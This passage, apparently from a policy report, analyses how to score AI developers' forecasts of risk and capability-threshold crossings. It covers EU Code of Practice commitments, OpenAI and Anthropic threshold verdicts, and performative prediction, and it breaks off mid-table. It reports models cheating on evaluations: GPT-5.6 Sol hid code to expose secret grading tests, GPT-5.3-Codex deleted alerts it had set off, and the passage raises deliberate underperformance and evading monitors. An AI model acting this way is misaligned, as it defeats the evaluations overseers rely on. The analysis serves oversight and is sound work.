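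The mistake would show up when AI changed one of the factors. If AI raised the success rate to 20% and everyone knew it, the model would predict 40 successes per group, but 80 would happen. This is a real worry because two of the three estimates of the number of attempts assume a success rate of about 10%, higher than the model's own 6.4%. The researchers checked their total by scaling it up to all ransomware gangs, which gave about $600 million a year in ransoms, compared with a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. But 400 attempts at 3.2% would give the same total, so this check can't detect the mistake. A scoring scheme should therefore score the factors as well as any total that resolves.

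Small errors in the same direction are worse because they multiply. If each of the nine steps had an 80% chance of success instead of 74%, the overall chance would be 13% instead of 6.4%. A developer that believed 80% but reported 74% for each step would about halve its estimate of the risk, while worsening its expected Brier score by only 0.0036 per step. Breaking a model into many parts gives more forecasts to score, but it also gives a developer more chances to understate the risk slightly.

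### Steps that depend on one another

Jackson and colleagues note that some simple models of cyber risk treat their variables as independent or only weakly correlated. As with the pool of mortgages, this assumption can badly understate the risk when one cause affects several steps at once.

Suppose half of all companies are poorly defended, and an attacker has a 94% chance of succeeding at each of nine steps against them. The other half are well defended, and the chance at each step is 54%. The average chance at each step is 74%, and raising that to the ninth power gives a 6.7% chance of completing all nine. The true rate is 29%, the average of 0.94⁹ and 0.54⁹, because nearly all the successful attacks are against the poorly defended half.

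The cyber models avoid this in principle by using the chance of each step given that the attacker succeeded at the one before. In the example, that chance starts at 74% and climbs to about 94%, because the remaining attackers are mostly inside weak companies. The wording of a scored question therefore matters. If a trial tested each step separately on every company, the success rate would be 74% at all nine steps. A developer that forecast 74% for each step would then get an excellent score while underestimating the overall risk more than fourfold.

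The researchers leave out some other connections. More criminals would probably attempt an attack if it became easier, but the models do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success. The tests may also fail to reveal everything a system can do, either because the testers did not try hard enough or because the system deliberately underperformed. That would lower the estimates for every factor that depends on AI, in every scenario, so the errors could not cancel out.

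### Scenarios that nobody modelled

Modellers usually allow for unforeseen routes to an outcome by adding a small probability for everything the model omits. Murray and colleagues set this probability to zero for simplicity and acknowledge that their models do not cover every path. They also acknowledge a bias towards attacks that have been common in the past. They think this bias is defensible in a forecast of the next twelve months, because new kinds of attack are likely to be a small share of the total over that period.

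Experts had suggested to the modelers that AI agents might themselves become a new kind of attacker, but all nine scenarios start with a number of human attackers. Even perfect forecasts of every factor in them would not have covered the year's most prominent AI security incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face.

A developer that leaves out a scenario in effect gives it a probability of zero, without being penalised if the scenario occurs. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so many omissions would probably be unintentional. The scheme's organisers could reduce omissions by setting the list of scenarios and requiring a forecast for "anything else", although that forecast would be the hardest to score.

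### Understating the factor that nobody scores

Even a complete model with independent steps has a weakness that a developer could exploit on purpose. Suppose a developer believes that people will make 10 serious attempts this year to use its models for a mass attack, that 10% of attempts will get past its safeguards, that 5% of those will complete the attack, and that 2% of completed attacks will become a catastrophe. It expects

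10 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001

catastrophes a year, or about one in a thousand years. A regulator scores the first three factors, using the developer's logs, outside testers and controlled trials. Nobody can score the fourth. If the developer reports the first three honestly and gives 0.002 for the last, its estimate becomes

10 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001.

The developer has cut its reported risk tenfold and gets the same score it would have gotten with an honest report. It can even cite its good score on the other factors as a reason to trust the total.

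If the developer had instead made the tenfold cut in the second factor and reported that 1% of attempts would get past its safeguards, two years with ten attempts in each would typically produce a record more than ten times as likely under the true 10% as under the reported 1%. Only catastrophes would reveal the cut in the last factor, and only about 2% of completed attacks would become catastrophes. At 0.05 completed attacks a year, the first catastrophe would take about 1,000 years on average. Until then, every completed attack that stopped short of catastrophe would count slightly in favour of the false 0.2%.

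The temptation is strongest where the last factor is large and vague, so a scheme should extend the scored part of the chain as close to the catastrophe as possible. It should also define each factor, because a developer that chooses where one ends and the next begins can move risk into the unscored part. The cyber models assume that attackers have full access to AI, and Murray and colleagues propose adding a probability that they get it. This factor, which reflects safeguards, needs particular care because the developer knows more about it than anyone else and has the most to gain from understating it.

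A regulator could stop developers from understating the last factor by having an outside panel estimate it and applying the same figure to every company. Differences between companies' totals would then come only from factors that someone had scored. But the sceptics and the worried group in the adversarial collaboration differed about 170-fold on a factor of this kind, so a panel drawn from one group or the other could be wrong by much more than the tenfold understatement that tempted the developer.

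## The European Code of Practice: developers' forecasts of reaching higher risk tiers

Several of the largest AI developers have promised to forecast one kind of precursor, the crossing of a capability threshold. The promise is part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts wrote to help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act.

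### What signatories have promised

The Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security or society. The Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out one way to do this. Each signatory writes a framework that divides each systemic risk into tiers, which work like capability thresholds, and describes the safeguards needed at each tier. Under Measure 1.1(2)(c), the signatory must also estimate when it will "have a model that exceeds the highest systemic risk tier already reached" by its existing models.

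These estimates can be time ranges, such as "between 12 and 24 months from now", or probability distributions, such as "30% within a year and 65% within two years". The developer has to justify its estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. It may draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other developers.

The forecasts matter because safeguards take time to build. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample of what a developer's framework could look like, requires some protections against theft to be in place before the company develops a model at the higher tier. A developer that expects to reach the tier in two years but gets there in one may not have them ready.

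The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so many of the 21 probably don't have to provide a forecast.

Signing is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states, have confirmed that companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories get less paperwork, and the Commission has said that its enforcement will focus on whether they follow the Code. So although no company had to promise these forecasts, the Commission's AI Office could question a signatory that ignored the promise. The office's enforcement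 powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq).

A signatory must reassess its framework at least every 12 months after releasing a model, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that the risk is no longer acceptable. It must log every change with a date and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of each version within five business days of confirming it. In a few years the office could therefore hold the dated forecasts from named companies that it would need to build a track record. However, the yearly reassessment covers only whether the framework is adequate and whether the company followed it, and nobody has to compare last year's estimates with what happened.

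### What developers have published

Published estimates are hard to find. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released on 28 May 2026 as a public summary of its full framework, defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over a model. It gives no date, range or probability for reaching a higher tier. The full framework that goes to the AI Office may contain estimates, but outsiders have no forecast from OpenAI to score and cannot tell whether any has come due.

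OpenAI's framework also shows a gap in the measure. A developer must give estimates only for risks that it has divided into tiers, and OpenAI has not yet done this for harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. If a developer's models reached its top tier, it would have to define a higher one and forecast that, because the Code requires at least one tier that the models have not reached.

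A date forecast also needs an event that someone can date. OpenAI's highest cyber tier includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Reasonable people could disagree by months about when a model first did this in "many" systems. A tester could more easily date METR's example of a cyber tier, which a model reaches when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A model can reach METR's tier for AI research either by completing realistic machine learning projects of the same length half the time or by making researchers more than twice as fast, which is much harder to measure.

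The resolution rule also has to specify in advance which event sets the date, because a developer could finish training a model in March, discover its abilities in May and announce them in July. The words "have a model" suggest that an unreleased model counts, which would favour March. But OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, so its announcement could also come before any model reaches the tier.

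### The plan for joint forecasts

Signatories meet in a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the Code. At its meeting on 27 March 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, presented the idea of asking signatories forecasting questions twice a year, then aggregating and anonymising their answers. Developers could use the resulting joint forecasts in their own estimates, as the measure allows.

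The AI Office does not appear to have announced a decision on the plan by early October 2026. The Taskforce met again on 17 July. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes discussions of copyright, how to monitor models after release, and when a developer may take more risk because a competitor has. It describes no discussion of forecasts. On 29 August the office sent developers its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq, the safety requests covered security, outside testing and monitoring of released models.

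### Scoring a forecast with a deadline

Suppose a developer gives a 30% chance of reaching the next tier within a year, and one of its models reaches it in month eight. The developer's Brier score is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. A developer that had given 70% would have scored 0.09. If no model had reached the tier by the end of the year, the two scores would be reversed. A single result is weak evidence of who forecasts better, because it is only 2.3 times as likely under the 70% forecast as under the 30% one.

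Developers may revise their estimates during the year, so the scorer has to decide how much each version counts. Suppose the developer says 30% for six months, then raises its forecast to 80%, and reaches the tier two months later. One fair method is to give each month of the year a twelfth of the total weight and to count the four months after the crossing as zero:

(6 × 0.49 + 2 × 0.04 + 4 × 0) / 12 ≈ 0.25.

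Averaging over only the eight months in which the question was open would give 0.38, but it would reward developers for overstating the chance of a crossing. Each month's forecast would count for an eighth of the score if the crossing came in month eight, but only a twelfth if it never came. A developer that believed the chance was 30%, and expected any crossing to come in month eight, would then get its best expected score by reporting 39%.

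A deadline also gives developers an incentive to delay. The developer that forecast 30% scores 0.49 if it reaches the tier on the last day of the year and 0.09 if it does so a day later, so it could greatly improve its score by postponing a test. A developer that forecast 70% scores better if it reaches the tier than if it holds back, so scoring could slightly reward a company for acquiring a dangerous ability on schedule. The scorer could cancel the forecast if the developer pauses work for safety reasons, but then a company might announce a pause to escape a bad score.

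### Scoring a whole distribution of dates

A scorer can avoid relying on one deadline by asking developers for the probability that they will reach the next risk tier by each of several dates, then calculating a Brier score for each date. In the table, developers A and B have each given these probabilities, and each reaches its next tier in month eight.

| Months after the forecast | A's probability by then (%) | B's probability by then (%) | Tier reached by then? | A's Brier score | B's Brier score |
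|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 40 | No | 0.010 | 0.160 |
| 12 | 30 | 70 | Yes | 0.490 | 0.090 |
| 18 | 50 | 85 | Yes | 0.250 | 0.023 |
| 24 | 65 | 95 | Yes | 0.123 | 0.003 |
| Average | | | | 0.218 | 0.069 |

B does better overall, although A was closer at six months. The average is a proper score because each row is.

Statisticians call this the ranked probability score. If the scorer checks every day instead of every six months and adds up the results, the total is in days, and for a developer that names a single date with complete certainty, it equals the number of days the forecast was off. A developer gains less from a delay under this system. With monthly checks over two years, moving A's crossing from month 12 to month 13 would change only the month-12 row and improve A's average by 0.4/24, or about 0.017, compared with 0.40 under a single deadline.

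The logarithmic score can also grade a distribution. It is the logarithm of the probability the developer gave to the period when the crossing happened. A gave 20% to months 7 to 12 and scores −1.61, while B gave 30% and scores −1.20. But this score doesn't depend on how close the rest of the probability was to that period. A developer that put the other 80% on the following six months gets the same score as one that put it on the 2040s, though the first would have been far better prepared. The ranked score therefore seems better for forecasts that guide the building of safeguards.

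Some signatories may give only a time range, which the Code allows. A range as wide as "between one and ten years" is likely to be right but not very useful. A range can be scored only if the developer says how likely the tier is to be reached within it. For an 80% range, a suitable score is the width of the range in months plus ten times the number of months by which the actual date falls outside it, with lower scores being better. If the developer reaches the tier in month eight, a range of months 12 to 24 scores 12 + 10 × 4 = 52, and a range of months 6 to 30 scores 24.

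The factor of ten makes this score proper. Starting the range a month earlier always adds one penalty point and removes ten if the crossing comes before the range starts, so it lowers the expected penalty only while the chance of such an early crossing is more than one in ten. The same reasoning applies to the late end. A developer therefore does best with a range that leaves a 10% chance on each side, as an 80% range should.

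### When the date has not yet arrived

Many of these forecasts will still be open when someone wants to score them. Suppose a year has passed and neither developer has reached its next tier. The scorer can use the rows of the table that have come due and leave the rest for later. On those rows, A scores 0.01 and 0.09, an average of 0.05, and B scores 0.16 and 0.49, an average of about 0.33. Under the logarithmic score, each developer gets the logarithm of the probability it gave to any date after month 12. A gave 70% and scores −0.36, while B gave 30% and scores −1.20. Neither method scores the developers' forecasts for the second year.

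Scoring a forecast only once a crossing happens rewards developers for overstating the risk. Suppose the true chance of a crossing within a year is 30% for every developer, and lower scores are better. Across all forecasts, a developer that says 30% has an expected score of 0.21, and one that says 90% has an expected score of 0.57. But if the scorer counts only the forecasts that ended in a crossing, the developer that said 30% gets 0.49 and the one that said 90% gets 0.01. Adding up the scores in month nine creates the same bias, because by then some forecasts may have resolved as yes but none can have resolved as no.

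Scoring everyone's forecasts on the same dates, as S&P does with its cohorts, avoids this bias. A developer that drops a tier or leaves the Code should still receive scores for the dates that had passed by then.

### What anonymity gains and loses

A developer's forecast of when it will reach the next risk tier reveals its plans. If it gives an 80% chance of a major advance in cyber abilities within six months, its rivals learn roughly when to expect its next model, and its investors and customers may be alarmed. EU confidentiality rules cover what developers send to the AI Office, but a named forecast that the whole Taskforce could read would be less protected. Developers would probably answer more candidly if nobody could trace their answers, though nobody appears to have tested this on AI companies.

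A joint forecast of a 50% chance that at least one signatory will reach the next cyber tier within six months would give hospitals and banks a reason to prepare quickly, whichever company gets there first. It may also be more accurate than most individual forecasts, as the median forecast was in the XPT.

An anonymous average can show whether the industry as a whole expects too many crossings or too few, but not which developers forecast their own models' capabilities well. Suppose five developers answer the question about their own models. Two say 60% and three say 10%, so the average is 30% and the expected number of crossings is 1.5. Two crossings then happen. If they were at the two companies that said 60%, the average of the five Brier scores is 0.07. If they were at two of the companies that said 10%, it is 0.47. The published average and the number of crossings are the same in either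 case, so an outsider would judge the forecasts equally good.

Without individual scores, developers also lose most of the incentive to be accurate, because a careless answer has no consequences for the company. Publishing only the average doesn't fully hide individual forecasts in a small group. If three developers take part and the published average is 40%, the one that forecast 10% can work out that the other two averaged 55%.

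The Forecasting Research Institute or another outside body could instead score each developer separately and keep the names private. It could tell each company its own score and publish all the scores without names, or with names after several years, when the plans would no longer be sensitive. A regulator could then ask a company for its score. Developers might be less candid if they knew this could happen, but a proper scoring rule would give them some reason to stay honest.

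Publishing the average could also lead signatories to copy it. A signatory may base its own estimate on joint forecasts, so a cautious legal department would find it safest to put the latest average in the company's framework. If many did so, the named estimates would converge, and the next average would partly repeat the last one. Asking each company for its estimate before showing it the average would reduce this problem.

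The AI Office could check how candid the named estimates are if signatories answered the same questions in their frameworks and in the anonymous survey. For example, if the average estimated chance of reaching the next tier within a year were 15% in the frameworks and 40% in the survey, the office would know that some companies were reporting lower estimates than they believed, but not which ones.

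## Capability thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic: developers deciding their own outcomes

To score a forecast that a model will reach a higher tier, someone has to decide whether it has, and at present that is usually the developer. A proper scoring rule then rewards the developer for accurately forecasting its own verdict, rather than whether the model has the ability. Suppose a developer believes there is a 50% chance that its next model will have some dangerous ability, and expects to acknowledge the ability only 70% of the time if the model has it. The recorded outcome will be "yes" with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%, so the developer gets its best expected score by forecasting 35% instead of 50%.

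### How OpenAI turns tests into a verdict

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's safety policy, tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and "Critical" if it opens a new route. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical model.

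OpenAI runs automated tests on each model. For each test, it sets an indicative threshold beforehand, which is a score suggesting that the model may have the ability being tested. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper investigation. It considers the scores but relies on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees both. Outside tests are optional. A forecaster who knew every score in advance could therefore still be wrong about whether OpenAI will decide that a model has crossed the threshold.

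### "High" in February, "Critical" in September

In November 2025, OpenAI wrote in the safety report for its model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it expected models to cross the High threshold for cybersecurity "in the near future". This was a forecast of a precursor, though it gave no date or probability. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex less than three months later, on 5 February 2026.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level, though it had no definitive evidence that it had. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that it was the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). A forecasting question about whether OpenAI would treat a model as High would have resolved as yes that day, but one about whether the model had the ability would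 have stayed open.

OpenAI's staff based the verdict on three tests: hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications (a benchmark called CVE-Bench), and simulated attacks on whole networks. A model had to pass all three to be rated High, but passing didn't guarantee the rating. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass them all. OpenAI says the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, wasn't consistent enough, and CVE-Bench is meant to measure consistency. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% on that benchmark and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, that is a difference of about three attempts in 102, which could easily be luck. If the passing score lay between the two, luck may have decided whether GPT-5.3-Codex met one of the three conditions. The network test showed a clearer gain, from eight of 15 scenarios to 12. But Irregular, a security company that also tested GPT-5.3-Codex,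 found that it solved none of the challenges in a suite of multi-stage attacks.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. To be Critical, a model must be able either to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had applied a capability label when it used the same wording in February, but this time it introduced stricter security controls without applying the label. It applied the Critical label on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that this was the first time any model had reached that level under the framework.

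Suppose that in July a developer in OpenAI's position had forecast an 80% chance of reaching Critical by 31 August. Its Brier score would be 0.04 if the August announcement counted as reaching Critical and 0.64 if only the September one did.

The strongest evidence for the September verdict came from tests by OpenAI's own experts. They gave Astra the source code of a browser and an operating system kernel, asked it to break into each, and supervised it without offering ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The version tested lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. It broke the kernel's defences within 12 hours.

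Irregular also tested Astra, which solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. These results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's, because OpenAI let the model use the web and up to 64 subagents (helper copies working in parallel), whereas Irregular tested it without internet access. Still, the definition of Critical requires "many" hardened systems, and the expert assessments covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI's discussion of its cyber benchmarks gives no score that would amount to Critical. The verdict may well be right, but a sceptic could have concluded from the same evidence that Astra had not yet reached the threshold.

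### The biology verdicts

OpenAI's biology tests come closer to a rule that could resolve a forecast, because each has a stated threshold. Astra passed three of the four tests for High. One of the three is a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory know-how, with a threshold of 80%. Astra answered 63% correctly, but it passed because OpenAI counts refusals as correct, which raises the score to 90%. That is a cautious choice, since a model that refuses may well be able to answer correctly. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that also tested Astra, excludes refused questions from its scores, which would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86%. Astra fails only if refusals count as wrong, so a forecast about this test would have to specify how to count them.

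Astra passed none of the four tests for Critical in biology. It came closest on predicting how well variants of a virus shell will assemble, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.6. OpenAI set that threshold provisionally, on advice from internal and external experts, and expects to change its methods and thresholds as it learns more. OpenAI still rates Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement in the system card, which it amended as recently as 29 September.

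Anthropic also judged in September 2026 that it had reached one of the thresholds it had defined for chemical and biological weapons but not the next. A forecast made at the start of the year would be hard to score against that judgment, because Anthropic revised its policy in February and, according to thezvi, reworded its threshold definitions for its August risk report.

### One model, three time horizons

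METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. For example, it hid code in its submissions to reveal the secret tests used to grade them. METR's estimates are below, with how each would resolve the question of whether the time horizon exceeds 24 hours.

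| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Over 24 hours? | Brier score of a 30% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 | No | 0.09 |
| Attempt discarded | 71 | 13 to 11,400 | Yes | 0.49 |
| Counts as success | Over 270 | Not given | Yes | 0.49 |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives GPT-5.6 a figure of 11.3 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, that is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Another of METR's figures is 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. When it discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks.

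If the question had been whether the time horizon exceeds eight hours, all three estimates would have led to the same answer. A resolver's choices matter more the closer a model is to the threshold, which is also when developers are most likely to disagree about the threshold.

Cheating should count as failure if the question is whether a model can do useful work, but it might be the relevant ability if the question is what the model could do to a computer system. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-5.3-Codex. In one simulated attack, the model found a password-like key in a log, used it to delete the alerts it had set off, and completed the task. OpenAI called this realistic but unintended, closed the loophole, and recorded a failure when the model couldn't complete the task without it.

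### How a developer could steer the result

The simplest way for a developer to keep a model below a threshold is to put little effort into drawing out its abilities. In OpenAI's network test, a model passes a scenario if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would pass 81% of the time, but only 34% of the time if it had four attempts. If OpenAI had stopped its browser test after 24 hours, it would have found no working attack. Under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to use the strongest set-up available and treat the results as a lower bound, but it decides how much effort is enough. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and OpenAI doubts that it could reliably catch Astra underperforming on purpose.

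If a company requires proof before it says a model has crossed a capability threshold, less testing makes a "no" more likely, but if it says so whenever it can't rule the ability out, less testing makes a "yes" more likely. A company that chooses between these standards after seeing the results could reach either verdict without falsifying anything.

A developer that had forecast a 90% chance of reaching High could also improve its score by applying the label early as a precaution. Regulators should want early labels because they bring safeguards, so penalising them would be a mistake. A scheme could instead score separate forecasts of whether the company will apply the label and whether the model will have the ability.

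A company can also choose when to test. OpenAI's framework requires tests before release and lets the company decide whether a model needs them earlier. Under the framework, OpenAI should also halt development of a model it labels Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI applied that label to Astra four days after restarting a large training run and two days before releasing the model, by which time it had judged the safeguards sufficient. Its account doesn't suggest that it delayed the label on purpose, and it had paused some of Astra's training weeks before. But a company could avoid a halt by delaying the label until it had judged its safeguards sufficient.

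Finally, a developer can rewrite the threshold. When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it dropped persuasion from the categories it tracks and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of topics for further research. A 2024 forecast about a model reaching a given level of persuasion would then have had no threshold to be resolved against. But the wording of the Critical cyber threshold barely changed between April 2025 and September 2026, so a forecast about it could still have been resolved.

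None of this shows that either company has manipulated a verdict. Classifying Astra as Critical caused delays and extra costs for OpenAI, though the label also advertises the model's capability.

### Forecasting an event you control

A developer that can decide whether an event happens can always get a perfect Brier score of 0, either by forecasting 0% and preventing the event or by forecasting 100% and causing it. If it doesn't intervene, it expects a score of 0.25 for an event it believes has a 50% chance, but only 0.0099 for one it believes has a 1% chance. Scoring therefore gives developers the strongest reason to interfere with the most uncertain events, and hardly any extra reason to prevent rare ones.

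Complete control over an outcome is an extreme case, and more often a forecast only shifts the odds. OpenAI's framework calls for work on safeguards to begin once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, so a high forecast can trigger precautions. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues analyzed how this kind of influence affects forecasters' incentives to be honest in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023).

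Write f(p) for the probability of the event once the developer has reported p. An honest report is one that is still right after its own effects, so that f(p) = p. Oesterheld and colleagues call this a fixed point. The expected Brier score is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = p² + f(p)(1 − 2p).

Suppose that a bold forecast of reaching the next tier attracts money and staff, and that each extra ten percentage points in the forecast adds five to the true chance, so that a forecast of p makes the true chance f(p) = 0.15 + 0.5p. The only honest forecast is 30%, where p = f(p). But the developer's expected score is 0.15 + 0.2p, and lower scores are better, so it does best by reporting 0%, even though the true chance is then 15%.

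Suppose instead that warnings lead to precautions, with f(p) = 0.45 − 0.5p. The honest report is again 30%, but the expected score, 2p² − 1.4p + 0.45, is lowest at p = 0.35. The developer scores best by reporting 35%, although the true chance is then 27.5%.

These examples are not unusual. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases in which only one report is honest and a different report scores better. They also show that, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring report is almost never honest, excluding reports of exactly 0% or 100%. In their simulations with a rule equivalent to the Brier score, errors of more than five to ten percentage points were common.

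They also put a limit on the error. For a yes-or-no event scored with the Brier score, the report differs from the true probability by at most the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 50%. In the precautions example, this limit is 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075, which equals the gap between 35% and 27.5%.

This limit is too loose to help with rare precursors. Suppose the influence is only 0.1, so that raising the forecast by ten points raises the true chance by one point, and f(p) = 0.058 + 0.1p. The developer's best report is then 1%, which understates the event's 5.9% chance almost sixfold.

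Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no questions, a scorer who knows a limit on the influence can choose a proper scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like. Under a proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected score forms a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1. If the curve is smooth, the error is the influence multiplied by the curve's slope and divided by its curvature. For the curve e^(−50p), the slope divided by the curvature is always 1/50 in size, so an influence of 0.1 causes an error of no more than 0.2 percentage points. This rule hardly penalises mistakes about likely events, but that may be acceptable for a scheme meant mainly for rare ones.

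The method fails when there are more than two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can then make the error arbitrarily small. This limit applies to a developer that forecasts a distribution of dates for reaching its next tier and whose plans respond to that forecast.

### When prevention is what the regulator wants

If a developer has complete control, it can make the event's probability match any forecast p, so f(p) = p. Every forecast is then honest by definition, and the expected Brier score is p(1 − p). This is lowest at 0% and 100%, so the developer scores equally well by preventing the event or by causing it.

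An example from Oesterheld and colleagues shows the same indifference when the forecaster has less control over the outcome. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers act on the forecast. Reports of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate, because readers' reactions would make a run that likely. The expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, where lower is better, so the score does not favor an honest report of 10% over an honest report of 90%.

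For a harmful event, such as the theft of a model, a regulator wants the developer to forecast 0% and then prevent the event. The resulting good score would be weak evidence of forecasting skill, but that would be acceptable. To remove the incentive to cause harm, the regulator can add a fixed penalty each time the event happens. With a one-point penalty, a developer that forecasts 0% and prevents the event loses nothing, while one that forecasts 100% and causes it loses a point. Because the penalty doesn't depend on the forecast, a developer with no control over the event still has the same incentive to forecast honestly.

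Threshold crossings are harder to score. A regulator may well want a company to hold off on building a Critical model until its safeguards are ready, but not to build the model and avoid finding out what it can do. Both would be recorded as "no crossing", so a charge for each crossing would reward both. Only someone who can see the model and the tests can tell which happened.

### Fixing the rules in advance

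A developer could settle many of these disputes in advance by stating, along with its forecast, which version of the model it will test and when, what tools the model will have, how many attempts and hours it will get, and how refusals and cheating will count. It could also state the assumptions behind the forecast, such as the size of the training run it plans. It would need to specify how many systems count as "many", too. Under such a protocol, there would have been only one February verdict on GPT-5.3-Codex and one time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol.

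A rule set in advance might not have given the right answer. METR already counted cheating as failure as standard practice when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and it still doubts the result.

Tests also become obsolete as models improve. By September 2026 OpenAI had retired two tests it had used to assess High capability in cybersecurity, including CVE-Bench, because the latest models had saturated them. The tests in a protocol written for a two-year forecast would probably become obsolete before the forecast period ended. When OpenAI replaced two of its old biology tests, it ran them on Astra one last time and published the scores. A scheme could partly solve the problem by requiring this for any test that an open forecast depends on.

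### Outside resolvers

An outside body could run the tests or judge the results. It would make mistakes, but mistakes that don't depend on the developer's interests are less damaging. If the body is known to miss 20% of threshold crossings, a scorer can correct for that, as with the worn generators, but nobody can correct for a developer's bias without knowing its size.

Outside testing today falls well short of independent oversight. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and changed none of its conclusions. But METR also says OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

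METR reached its own conclusion that the model was not Critical in AI self-improvement. Since its own measurement had failed, it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores from OpenAI. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, measured abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, such as control over what its written reasoning reveals. It did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and it could not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent.

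A resolver would need access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse, enough time and computing power to test it thoroughly, a say in when testing happens, and the right to publish its verdict without the developer's approval. It would also need income that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill, because credit rating agencies faced a conflict of interest once they began charging the companies they rated.

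Evaluators who work inside the company could meet some of these needs. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could see early versions of a model, notice if the company put off a test, and check how hard its staff had tried. METR argues that outside tests just before release can't establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because finding that out requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

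The commitment was less than a month old in early October 2026. Its usefulness for resolving forecasts will depend on terms such as who employs the evaluators and whether they can publish a verdict the company disputes. The NRC's on-site inspectors, by contrast, report to the regulator.

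## Serious-incident laws: what their reports could settle

Forecasts of serious incidents should be easier to resolve than forecasts of threshold crossings, because developers are now legally required to report serious incidents to an outside authority. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all impose this duty. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the three state laws. The developer still judges first whether an event is serious enough to report, but officials can question that judgement, and a developer that fails to report risks a fine.

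### What developers must report

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

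| | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | California: SB 53 |
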